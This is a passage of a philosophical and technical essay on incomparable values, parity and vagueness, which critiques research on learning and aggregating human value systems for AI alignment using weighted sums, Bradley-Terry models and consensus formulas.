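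| Incomparability | neither is better, they are not equal, and no other positive relation holds | is wrong |
| Parity | neither is better and they are not equal, but a fourth positive relation holds | is wrong |

Donald Regan defended completeness for any two sufficiently well-specified things. On this view, the small-improvement test shows only how bad we are at judging. A career lasts for decades and is good or bad in dozens of ways, so someone who can't see which of two careers is better has little basis for concluding that neither is.

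Chang answers this objection with a case where ignorance does not seem to be the explanation. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee, sharp and pungent, and a cup of jasmine tea, warm and fragrant, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. Since the question is only how the drinks taste to you, it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The taste of the coffee might have faded from memory by the time you try the tea, so Chang offers a second example with two dresses, both in view at once.

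Regan could accept all this about drinks and dresses but still resist it for careers. Chang therefore imagines an appointments committee that must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in print. The members read everything, argue at length, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has. Chang says this is a positive finding, not an admission of uncertainty. If one candidate really is better, or the two are exactly equal, then careful people repeatedly make the same mistake, and Regan needs to explain why.

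She also has an argument that doesn't require judging any particular pair of careers. It starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than the career in music, and raises the pay until the legal career is better. The argument assumes that no one-dollar raise can make it go from worse to better, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If the legal career at that salary were exactly as good as the career in music, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar raise would then take it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption. So at that salary, the legal career is neither better than the career in music, nor worse, nor equally good.

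Someone who believes in hidden rankings has to deny the assumption and say that at some exact salary, a single dollar changes which career is better. This is hard to believe, but some philosophers already accept similarly exact cutoffs for heaps of sand and baldness, so the argument doesn't refute believers in hidden rankings. It suggests that if such rankings exist, an alignment score could match them only by luck, since there would be no way to check.

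The more popular rival explanation is that "better career" is vague in the way that "heap" and "bald" are, with borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. People who decline to say that L+ is better than M may be looking at a borderline case rather than denying that L+ is better.

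John Broome gave the vagueness view its most influential argument. It compares one musical career with a range of legal careers, from wretched to splendid. The wretched legal careers are worse than the musical career, the splendid ones are better, and some in between are not clearly either. Raz would say of these that it is false that the legal career is better and false that the musical career is better. Broome thinks that neither claim is true or false.

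Broome's argument relies on a rule he calls the collapsing principle. Under this rule, if it is false that music is better than a certain legal career, and not false that the legal career is better than music, then the legal career is better. If Raz is right about the zone, its upper edge must surely be blurred, since no particular salary marks the point where law becomes better. For a legal career on that edge, it is false that music is better, and neither true nor false that the legal career is better. But the principle then implies that the legal career is better, so it was not on a blurred edge. Broome concludes that a zone like Raz's could not have blurred edges and, since its edges would have to be blurred, that no such zone exists.

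Broome's conclusion depends on the principle that if a claim is not false and the opposite claim is false, then the first claim is true. Critics have produced many counterexamples to this principle, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about his conclusion. It also reports a less technical argument for his view, which is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so we need nothing more mysterious if vagueness explains the hard cases.

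Chang answers that hard cases don't behave like borderline ones. If Jack must put Herbert, a borderline case, into the "bald" or "not bald" pile, he may as well flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if Jack classifies Mozart as more creative than Michelangelo and Jill refuses to, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. Even after they list all the permissible ways to weigh the different sides of creativity, a question remains about which weighting to use.

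This is a good observation about scores, whoever is right about vagueness. Two people who weigh privacy and security differently do not think they are merely using the word "aligned" in different ways. The observation is less decisive as an argument against Broome, because it may help Regan more than Chang. If Jack and Jill really disagree about who is more creative, a natural explanation is that one of them is right.

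### Parity and the chain of sculptors

So far the argument suggests only that neither option is better than, worse than or equally as good as the other. Most people who accept this conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks they have overlooked a fourth relation, parity.

Chang's argument uses a chain of ever less gifted artists. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small-improvement test, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. The chain starts with Michelangelo, followed by a sculptor exactly like him but slightly worse in one respect, then another who is slightly worse again, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang then appeals to the principle that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable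 before. Mozart must then also be comparable with the slightly better sculptor one place up the chain, and with each one after that, up to Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, and since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, some other relation must.

She limits the principle in two ways. First, it applies only where one can balance the different respects against each other. Suppose the hospital refuses to balance privacy against security, and calls a system better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. System A, with 9 on privacy and 3 on security, is then incomparable with System B, which has 5 on each. The two remain incomparable if A's security rises to 4.9, but A becomes better than B once its security reaches 5, so a tiny improvement does make incomparable options comparable. Second, the principle does not cover changes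 that bring in a new value. A lawyer whose salary rises by small steps from $82,000 to $515,600 has at some point joined the upper class, which is a different sort of benefit from another dollar. Chang needs only one chain that avoids both problems, and she thinks the sculptors provide it.

The chain resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so that a single grain is a heap. Chang notes that sound arguments can have the same form, such as the proof that every number in the series 0, 1, 2, 3 is a natural number. But Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi and not more creative than Michelangelo, so "more creative" stops being true somewhere along the chain. If small changes can end that relation, it is not obvious why they can't also end comparability. Chang answers that losing comparability would be a much bigger change, because comparable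 things have some evaluative difference between them, even if it is zero, and incomparable things have none. She may be right, but the chain is unlikely to persuade readers who don't already share that intuition, which leaves the case for parity weaker than the case for unranked options.

Chang thinks it matters whether the two careers are incomparable or on a par. In her view, a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, so incomparability would leave many choices without a justification, while parity would not. Raz disagrees, arguing that if there are good reasons for each of two incomparable careers, reason supports choosing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a definition by Wlodek Rabinowicz that makes parity easier to grasp. One option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if rationality permits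 preferring either one. The dispute makes no difference for a single score, because the three-line proof requires only that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

### How people judge such cases

Most of this debate relies on what philosophers find plausible. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, were the first to ask other people. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave each three comparisons in a row. In the hard version of their first study, participants compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. They then compared the legal career plus two extra holidays with the artist's career, and finally with the original legal career. Each time they could answer "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse". In the easy version, both careers were in law, at two New York firms. A second study did the same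 with leisure, using an extra dollar in place of the holidays.

| | Lawyer or artist | Two law firms | Friends or sport | Two fitness clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 97 | 105 | 104 |
| Of those who first said "neither", share who still said "neither" after the improvement | 78.6% | 9.8% | 60.0% | not stated |
| Of those who said "neither" twice, share who called the improvement better than the original | 60.6% | one person | 70.8% | 20% |

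Two extra holidays settled the choice between two law firms for 84.7% of those who had been neutral, but settled the choice between being a lawyer and being an artist for only 21.4%. Evidently, people who answer "neither" do not always consider the options tied.

Messerli and Reuter's claim that a substantial majority of people violate transitivity in hard cases is true only of a small group selected by their earlier questions. Of the 99 people who compared law and art, most ranked one above the other, but 42 said that neither was better. Of those 42, 33 still said so after the improvement, and 20 of the 33 (60.6%) agreed that it was an improvement. So about a fifth of the participants gave all three answers that the small-improvement test needs, and in the leisure study about a sixth did. The 60.6% was not significantly above chance (p = 0.134), although the 70.8% was. The answers of the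 13 people who saw no benefit in two more holidays are not evidence either way, because for them there was no improvement to test. The other 20 people's answers do not show irrationality, a possibility that Messerli and Reuter leave open, because "better than" remains transitive in them.

Messerli and Reuter also say that their data seem to refute Regan. The data can't do that, because participants couldn't answer "I don't know" or "equally good". Someone who believed that one career was better but couldn't tell which could only answer "neither". They reply that if the options were merely nearly equal in value, a small incentive should have decided the choice. But not knowing which career is better doesn't mean that the gap is small. If law might be much better than art or much worse, an incentive as small as two holidays won't show which is better.

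In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tried to distinguish incomparability from other explanations. They asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture, then asked the 71 who said "neither" (the paper also gives the number as 73) how many extra holidays would make them choose one of the two. The average was 9.14 days. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing only for the holidays, so those who cared most about holidays should ask for the fewest. They found almost no correlation between how much people cared about holidays and how many they asked for (r = −0.07, p = 0.586), and took this to favour parity or rough equality, a related idea that James Griffin and Derek Parfit had proposed.

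The test is ingenious but doesn't work well. With 71 people, a correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true one as strong as −0.3. More importantly, the prediction should also hold for people who find the careers perfectly comparable, because anyone who values each holiday more should need fewer of them to make up for a given shortfall. If the answers don't show this, the most likely explanation is that people's ratings of how much they care about holidays are a poor measure of what a day off is worth to them. The best-supported result of the three studies is the difference between hard and easy cases, which any account of the small-improvement test, including Regan's, has to explain.

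### From Berlin's pluralism to the missing utility function

In *The Specification Trap*, first circulated in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed specification of human values is enough for robust alignment. One of the three main supports for this claim comes from Isaiah Berlin, who, on Spizzirri's reading, held that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy have no common measure. A utility function needs a complete ranking of the states of the world. According to Spizzirri, Berlin's value pluralism denies that such a ranking exists, so no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, and any attempt must weigh the values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting rankings, or leave some values out.

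The weak point is the claim that pluralism denies the existence of a ranking. Berlin's thesis, as Spizzirri states it, is about values, while a utility function ranks states of the world. There are two steps between them, from many values to no common unit and from no common unit to unranked options, and neither is automatic. Suppose the hospital decides that privacy always comes before security, which it uses only to break ties. It now has two values and no rate of exchange between them, since no gain in security makes up for any loss of privacy. Yet it can rank every system, and if the ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula

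11 × privacy + security

reproduces its ranking exactly. (The 11 is not a price. Any larger number would do as well.) One may think this a foolish policy for a hospital, but it is a consistent utility function for plural values without a common unit.

Spizzirri's content moderation example has the same gap. Spizzirri is surely right that no weighting of free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy resolves every conflict without sacrificing something that matters. But an option that sacrifices something can still be better than the alternative. Taking down a credible death threat, for example, sacrifices some free expression and is still better than leaving it up.

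The argument needs the premise that some options are unranked, which the small-improvement test can supply. Given one pair like Raz's careers, the three-line proof establishes Spizzirri's conclusion that no utility function represents human values completely. The repaired argument is sound if Raz or Chang is right. It is unsound if the careers have a ranking that nobody knows, and if Broome is right it shows only that no single utility function is uniquely correct. Spizzirri doesn't argue against either possibility, and supports Berlin's position mainly by noting how influential it is. One unranked pair makes a utility function incomplete, but how much harm the function does depends on how often such pairs occur in the choices an AI system faces, which the argument doesn't address.

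Spizzirri goes further and says that there are no correct weights. Even if no single set of weights is correct, many are plainly wrong. Suppose one system is rated 10 on privacy and 0 on security, and another is rated 9 on both. The first is better on privacy, but a hospital that chose it would be making a mistake, much as it would be a mistake to rank Talentlessi above Mozart.

One alternative to a single score is to keep a Pareto front. Spizzirri replies that the system must still act, and that choosing one option from the front requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice that gives up the claim to be aligned, or a human decision every time. This is a useful warning to engineers, because a system that always picks from the same end of the front is in effect applying weights that nobody chose. But an arbitrary choice gives up alignment only if another remaining option would have served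 the values better. Once a hospital has ruled out the plainly bad systems and the options left are truly unranked, none of them would serve its values better than the others. Likewise, someone who chooses the clarinet over law after long thought has not misjudged law, and has not measured the two careers on a common scale.

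## Simulated firefighters and the step from ranking to weighted sum

Someone who can rank every career and every tax system may still not rank them by a weighted sum. Recent work on software that learns people's values shows what a weighted sum requires beyond a complete ranking. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) want a program to learn from people's comparisons what each value means in a given setting and how much each person cares about it. In one of their settings, a simulated firefighter in a burning building can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or find out more about the building. The two values at stake are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all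 else.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define alignment with a value as a ranking of action sequences. Of any two sequences, one is more aligned with professionalism, for example, or they are tied. A person's value system is an overall ranking of the same sequences. These rankings are all ordinal, so they give the order of the sequences but not the size of the gaps between them. The researchers then represent each value's ranking by numbers and assume that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of those numbers, with positive weights that add up to 1.

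### A sequence that no weights choose

Suppose three ways of fighting the fire have the following scores. (The example is not from the paper.)

| Sequence | Professionalism | Proximity | Total with equal weights | Total after taking square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Daring | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The balanced sequence is on the Pareto front, because each of the others beats it on one value only by doing worse on the other, but no choice of weights gives it the highest total. If professionalism has weight w, the cautious, balanced and daring sequences total w, 0.4 and 1 − w, and either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. On a graph, the balanced sequence lies below the straight line joining the other two, and a weighted sum never picks such a point. As weight moves gradually from professionalism to proximity, the choice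 jumps straight from the cautious sequence to the daring one.

Taking the square root of every score leaves the ones and zeros unchanged and raises 0.4 to about 0.63. The three sequences keep the same order under each value, so their alignment with each value, as the paper defines it, is unchanged. But the balanced sequence now has the highest weighted sum for any weight on professionalism between about 0.37 and 0.63, including equal weights. The two rankings therefore don't determine whether a weighted sum can rank the balanced sequence first.

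Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have a partial answer to this, because they also assume that a sequence's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores. That assumption usually rules out replacing the scores with their square roots. If one rescue is worth 1 and four rescues are worth 4, taking square roots would leave one rescue worth 1 but make four worth 2, when adding them up still gives 4. Under the same assumption, comparisons between many sequences can also fix the spacing of the scores within a value. For example, if four small steps tie with one big step, the big step is worth four small ones.

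But this leaves the exchange rate between the values as open as it was for the hospital. In their simulation, the researchers gave containing the fire a score of 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity, and gave attacking it with the equipment ready 0.6 and 0.7. For that one step, containing the fire is better if professionalism has a weight above 0.71. If all the proximity scores were halved, a weight above 0.56 would be enough. A firefighter with a weight of 0.6 on professionalism would therefore attack the fire under the original scores and contain it under the halved ones.

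Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the problem in a companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare a car trip through a city centre with one on a highway. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, against 2.1 and 1.2 for the highway. For a driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the highway wins. They warn that such results depend on the units of measurement. If the unit of time were half as long, the same weights would give −9.2 and −9.6, and the city route would win.

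Weighted sums have a good defence against the balanced sequence example. A fire brigade that tossed a coin between the cautious and daring sequences would average 0.5 on each value over many fires, which is better than the balanced sequence's 0.4 on each. If only long-run averages matter, the brigade loses nothing by never choosing the balanced sequence. But in any one fire the crew would be entirely cautious or entirely daring, so people who want some of each value in every fire have a reason to reject the coin toss.

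### When values can be added

A person's overall ranking can itself justify addition if it has the right structure. The economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions for this in 1960, and Luce and Tukey gave theirs in 1964.

With three or more values, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that how someone trades off some of the values must not depend on how well an option does on the rest. Train passengers easily violate this. On a ten-minute journey, a passenger might prefer a 5-euro standing ticket to a 15-euro ticket with a seat, but on a five-hour journey they might pay the extra 10 euros to sit. If separate scores for fare, seating and journey time were added up, a longer journey would change both tickets' totals by the same amount, so it could never change which ticket was better.

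With two values, independence requires only that the ranking of levels on one value be the same at every level of the other, which isn't enough to justify adding. Two values also need double cancellation. Write (a, y) for an option with level a of the first value and level y of the second. The condition is:

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

Every sum satisfies this. Adding the two inequalities in the first half puts b and y on both sides, where they cancel, leaving the inequality in the second half.

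Someone's preferences about a packed lunch can violate it, for example if they value a bread roll at 1, a slice of cheese at 1, and a roll with a slice of cheese in it at 3.

| First lunch | Worth | Second lunch | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rolls, no cheese | 6 | 1 roll, 4 slices | 6 |
| 1 roll, 2 slices | 4 | 4 rolls, no cheese | 4 |
| 6 rolls, 2 slices | 10 | 4 rolls, 4 slices | 12 |

The first two rows are ties, so double cancellation requires 6 rolls and 2 slices to be at least as good as 4 rolls and 4 slices. But this person prefers the 4 and 4, which make four sandwiches instead of two. The person can rank every possible lunch, and more bread or more cheese is always better, but no separate scores for bread and cheese, whether square roots or any other rescaling, add up to totals that match this ranking. Some values may combine in the same way. A firefighter's skill and determination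 to save people arguably each make the other more valuable.

If a ranking does meet the conditions, is complete and transitive, and satisfies some technical requirements (such as options that vary finely enough), then each value can be given scores whose sum reproduces the ranking. Those scores are unique except for the choice of a zero for each value and one unit that all the values share. The hospital lacked this shared unit when it averaged privacy and security. The unit comes from the person's overall ranking and can't be found by ranking options on one value at a time.

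In the companion paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a program can replace the true scores with learned ones without changing the ranking under any set of weights, if the two sets of scores differ only by a constant for each value and one positive multiplier shared by all values. The guarantee would fail if each value had a different multiplier.

### How comparisons become differences

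To get numbers out of comparisons, both papers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every option a score s and assumes that the probability of picking A over B is

P = exp(s(A)) ÷ (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. Rearranging the formula gives

s(A) − s(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)).

| How often people pick A over B | s(A) − s(B) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
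| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |

The model infers the distance between two options' scores from how inconsistently people choose between them. If people nearly always pick A over B, A's score must be far above B's, and if they often pick B, the two scores must be close. If people always made the same choice, the model could recover only the order, because the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

The unit of the resulting scale is therefore an amount of noise, so a weighted sum of two values depends on how noisy the judgments of each one are. Suppose 88% of judgments favour sequence A on professionalism, and 88% favour sequence B on proximity. Both gaps are 2, so with equal weights the sequences tie. Then the people who judge proximity get tired, and their judgments become twice as noisy. Only 73% now favour B, the gap in proximity shrinks to 1, and A wins overall, even though neither sequence has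 changed and nobody cares less about saving lives.

A program that learns the weights from people's overall choices can correct for this by doubling the weight of proximity relative to professionalism, and its predictions will be as good as before. But anyone who read the weights as measures of importance would think that people had come to care more about proximity, when the weights had changed because the judges were tired. Comparisons between people are safer, provided that everyone's weights apply to the same scores. If Ann's ratio of proximity weight to professionalism weight is three times Bob's, it will stay three times Bob's whatever units the scores use.

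The simulated firefighters answer from fixed scores and weights. They give 1 if they prefer the first sequence, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 if they are indifferent. In training, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replace 1 with 0.9 and 0 with 0.1 so that the program doesn't fit the answers too closely. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the target gap between the two sequences' scores is then about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) for every strict preference, however slight or strong. The program has to work out the real spacing from the comparisons taken together.

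This format also turns unranked options into ranked ones. Someone who judges careers in law and music as Raz does would prefer better-paid law to law, but could only answer "indifferent" when comparing either with music. No scores fit all three answers. With the training targets above, the best compromise scores music about 0.58 above law and 0.58 below better-paid law, although the person accepted neither ranking. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, the forerunner of both papers, acknowledges that incommensurable values can leave preferences incomplete, but it uses the same three answer options.

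In the companion paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reduce the dependence on noise by asking for graded answers. An expert says how strongly one sequence beats another on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program converts 0.88 to a gap of exactly 2. For experts who can't be so precise, the paper suggests rating each sequence from 1 to some maximum and using the difference between the ratings as the gap. The unit is then one point on the rating scale. If experts rated professionalism out of 10 and proximity out of 5, the gaps in professionalism would tend to be about twice as large. Using the same scale for both would remove that distortion but, as with the hospital's average, would still require assuming that a point means the same on each value.

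### The reasons for a weighted sum

The best reason in the companion paper for using a weighted sum is computational. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and it works most easily when each step has its own reward. With a weighted sum, the program can combine the values at every step and add up the results, and the total is the same as if it had added up each value separately and then combined them. If the score used the square root of each value's total instead, a rescue at step ten would count for less after nine earlier rescues, so the program would have to keep track of the past. This is a good reason for an engineer to prefer weighted sums, but it has no bearing on whether people's values add.

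Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also want a high score on one value to make up for a low score on another, as it does for the driver who takes the highway. This rules out a strict order of priority but allows many formulas besides a weighted sum, including a sum of square roots and the product that Montes and Sierra used for equality and fairness.

Their third reason is that weights are easy to interpret, but one of their own simulations shows that weights can be misleading. On a map based on Shanghai's roads, a program observed a simulated driver whose weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and it learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The learned weights led to the same routes, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. They also matched the driver's true preferences in 95% of comparisons between random pairs of routes. But anyone interpreting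 them would wrongly conclude that the driver cared about sustainability.

The companion paper accepts that people's value systems need not be linear. It considers replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, but warns that the result would be much harder to interpret. As a compromise, it suggests using different weights in different contexts. For example, a driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. This would also suit the train passenger, who could have one set of weights for short journeys and another for long ones.

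### Simulated agents and Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their program on two simulated societies. The first has 15 firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights. The second has 28 agents, two for each of fourteen sets of weights, who judge how a car drives through a grid of streets. The car should reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy areas (comfort). Each agent compared 200 pairs of sequences on every value and another 200 pairs overall. The program trained on half of these answers and collected more during training, while the other half was kept for testing.

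The program learns one set of scores for the whole society, sorts the agents into groups and gives each group its own weights. The main measure is representativeness, the share of an agent's overall comparisons that their group's weighted sum predicts correctly, averaged over all agents. The table also includes the share of comparisons about comfort alone that the learned comfort scores predict correctly. All figures are averages over ten runs.

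| | Representativeness, firefighters | Representativeness, car | Comfort comparisons, car |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 0.968 | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| PbMORL, an earlier program | 0.922 | 0.890 | 0.649 |

The lead is clear for the firefighters and small for the car, where results varied by about 0.013 from run to run. PbMORL was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't group people by itself, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each agent to the set that fitted best.

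The new program got a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong but still predicted 91% of the overall ones correctly. A program can evidently predict people's choices well without measuring each of their values well, so high representativeness is weak evidence that a score called "comfort" measures comfort.

These tests show that if people's values are weighted sums, the program can find groups of like-minded people and predict most of their comparisons. They cannot show that people's values add, because the researchers gave every agent a weighted sum to begin with. The researchers also chose the agents' weights to cover what they call the "convex part of the Pareto front", which leaves out the concave parts, so no simulated firefighter could have the balanced sequence as a favourite.

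The tests also don't check whether the underlying scores are sensible. In the published table, evacuating people counts as slightly less professional when the firefighter knows the building well. The companion paper describes the opposite, with evacuation least professional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little. The table probably contains an error, but the program could score just as well with the error as without it, because the simulated agents judge by the same table.

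*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* evaluates its program on a survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each chose between two train routes nine times. The paper assumes that they cared about time, cost and comfort. It counts one route as more comfortable than the other if it has both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of the comparisons, neither route had both advantages, and the program could rank their comfort either way.

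With one set of weights for everybody, the weighted sum matched 80.7% of the choices, and comfort got about 99% of the weight. The paper suggests that the program may have used the 28% of pairs whose comfort ranking was left open. That seems likely, because its comfort score could also depend on price and travel time, so in those pairs it could favour whichever route people tended to choose. The score ranked every other pair correctly, which makes it a valid ordinal measure of comfort as the paper defines it, but the 99% weight is not evidence that Swiss passengers care about almost nothing else.

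Three sets of weights raised the match to 84.5%. On average, about 262 people were in a group that gave most weight to comfort, 88 in one that favoured time and 38 in one that favoured cost. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that favoured time, against 9% of the whole sample. The program had no information about why people were travelling, so this is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences. It doesn't show that passengers chose by weighted sum, because the paper compares one weighted sum with several, and another kind of rule might fit better. One could test this by asking passengers to make sets of three comparisons like those between the lunches, with fares and travel times instead of bread and cheese, and checking whether the third answer follows from the first two.

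## One value system for 34 European countries

The Swiss train passengers were easier to predict with three sets of weights than with one. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) instead merged the values of 34 European countries into one system. They wanted to know which values an AI system should follow when the people it serves disagree. Their method computes a consensus, and a parameter, p, controls how far that consensus shifts toward countries with unusual views.

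### From survey answers to numbers

The data come from the European Values Study, a survey that began in 1981 and takes place every nine years (European Values Study, *About EVS*). Lera-Leri and colleagues chose three of its questions and two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They stress that they meant to illustrate a method, not to describe what Europeans actually value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same questions and spells out the answer scales.

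| Question | Answers | What the answers become |
|---|---|---|
| How important is religion in your life? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | share of citizens who answer 1 or 2 |
| Are homosexual couples as good parents as other couples? | 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly) | a number from −1 to 1 |
| Can divorce be justified? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | a number from −1 to 1 |

The share from the first question serves as the country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness. In Poland 80% of people call religion important, so Poland prefers religiosity to degree 0.80 and permissiveness to degree 0.20. For the other two questions, the answers of religious citizens stand for how religiosity judges same-sex parents and divorce, and everyone else's answers stand for how permissiveness judges them. (The 2022 paper calls the first of these a judgement on adoption, although the survey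 asked about parenting.) Four of the countries look like this:

| Country | Preference for religiosity | Religious citizens: same-sex parents | Religious citizens: divorce | Others: same-sex parents | Others: divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Iceland | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Hungary | 0.46 | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.32 |

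### What p does

Take one column, such as the preference for religiosity. The consensus is the number c that makes this distance as small as possible:

(sum over countries of weight × |country's figure − c|^p)^(1/p).

The weight is either the same for every country or proportional to its population. With equal weights, the best c is the median when p = 1, because moving c away from the middle increases its distance from more countries than it reduces. When p = 2, the best c is the mean. As p grows, the largest distances matter more. At p = ∞ only the largest distance counts, so c is halfway between the two extremes, regardless of population or the values of the other 32 countries. For religiosity, the extremes are Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, which gives c = 0.58.

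*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds results for p = 2 and p = 3.

| p | Preference for religiosity, countries equal | Same, by population | Religious citizens on same-sex parents, countries equal | Same, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | −0.288 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.224 | −0.128 |
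| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.200 | −0.154 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.148 |

At p = 1, weighting countries by population changes the judgement of religious citizens on same-sex parents from negative to slightly positive. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat this as a change from rejection to acceptance, but on the survey's scale it is a move from about 3.6, between "neither agree nor disagree" and "disagree", to almost exactly "neither agree nor disagree".

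The positive sign is also fragile. A weighted median normally equals one country's figure, in this case apparently Switzerland's 0.01. The next country down is Czechia, at −0.09. Switzerland has little more than 1% of the total population, so a small change in the weights could make the median negative again. The weights are also odd, because Germany's religious citizens get the weight of the whole German population, although only 36% of Germans call religion important, compared with 80% of Poles. If each country were weighted by its number of religious citizens instead, the median would be about −0.2, based on 2021 populations.

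The 0.504 in the first row is even less informative. Most people call religion important in exactly 17 of the 34 countries. The two countries in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and every number between them has the same total distance to the 34 countries. A consensus of 0.49 would have been just as good, but it would have put permissiveness first. Lera-Leri and colleagues note that the preference for religiosity is barely noticeable at p = 1, but the method doesn't actually determine which value comes first.

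Similarly, at p = ∞, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 for the judgement of non-religious citizens on divorce, and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. Both are right, although only the later figure is close to the midpoint (about 0.16) between the extreme countries, Armenia at −0.45 and Sweden at 0.76. The formula at p = ∞ depends only on the largest distance across all the judgements. That distance occurs on same-sex parents, where non-religious citizens range from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so no consensus can get closer than about 0.78 to both. The divorce figure can then lie anywhere from 0 to 0.32 without creating a larger distance. For the same reason, the formula doesn't determine whether the religious consensus on divorce is positive or negative.

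### Utilitarian and egalitarian labels

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p an "ethical principle". They describe p = 1 as utilitarian, because it minimizes total disagreement, and p = ∞ as egalitarian, because it protects whoever is furthest from the consensus. These labels assume that a country's loss is proportional to its distance from the consensus. A utilitarian who thought that being twice as far away was four times as bad would minimize the sum of squared distances, which is p = 2 and gives the mean. Two people who agree about fairness could therefore choose different values of p because they disagree about how a country's loss grows with distance.

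The egalitarian concern also applies only between countries, not within them. At p = ∞, Georgia pulls the consensus toward religiosity as strongly as any country can, but the 6% of Georgians who don't call religion important affect the consensus only by lowering Georgia's figure from 1 to 0.94.

For values of p in between, the 2022 paper proposes a transition point, where the consensus is equally far from the p = 1 and p = ∞ results. This point depends on the data. With population weights, p = 2.5 counts as egalitarian for the judgements but slightly utilitarian for the preferences, so a decision-maker can't pick a moral principle and then look up its p.

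The second case in the 2024 paper covers individuals instead of countries. In it, 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. Earlier researchers had used the answers to estimate how each person ranked five values and whether each value was relevant to each policy for that person, coded as 1 or 0.

At p = 1 all 30 consensus entries for relevance were 0, because no value was relevant to any policy for more than half of the participants. Leadership came closest, with 45.2% considering it relevant to having the municipality take charge. At p = ∞ all 30 entries were 0.5 and all five values tied, because at least one participant was at each end of every scale. This is likely to happen in any large and varied group, and the egalitarian consensus will then be the middle of the scale regardless of what everyone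 else thinks. The mean did much better, because the mean of a column of ones and zeros is the share of people who consider a value relevant.

### What survives recoding

The countries' figures for same-sex parents and divorce are almost certainly averages of survey answers already. Albania's religious citizens, for example, have −0.64 on same-sex parents, while a median of answers on a five-point scale would be one of the five positions or halfway between two of them. Using p = 1 therefore almost certainly doesn't give the protection that medians offer for ordinal answers, which is that, unlike means, they survive any rescoring that preserves the order of the answers.

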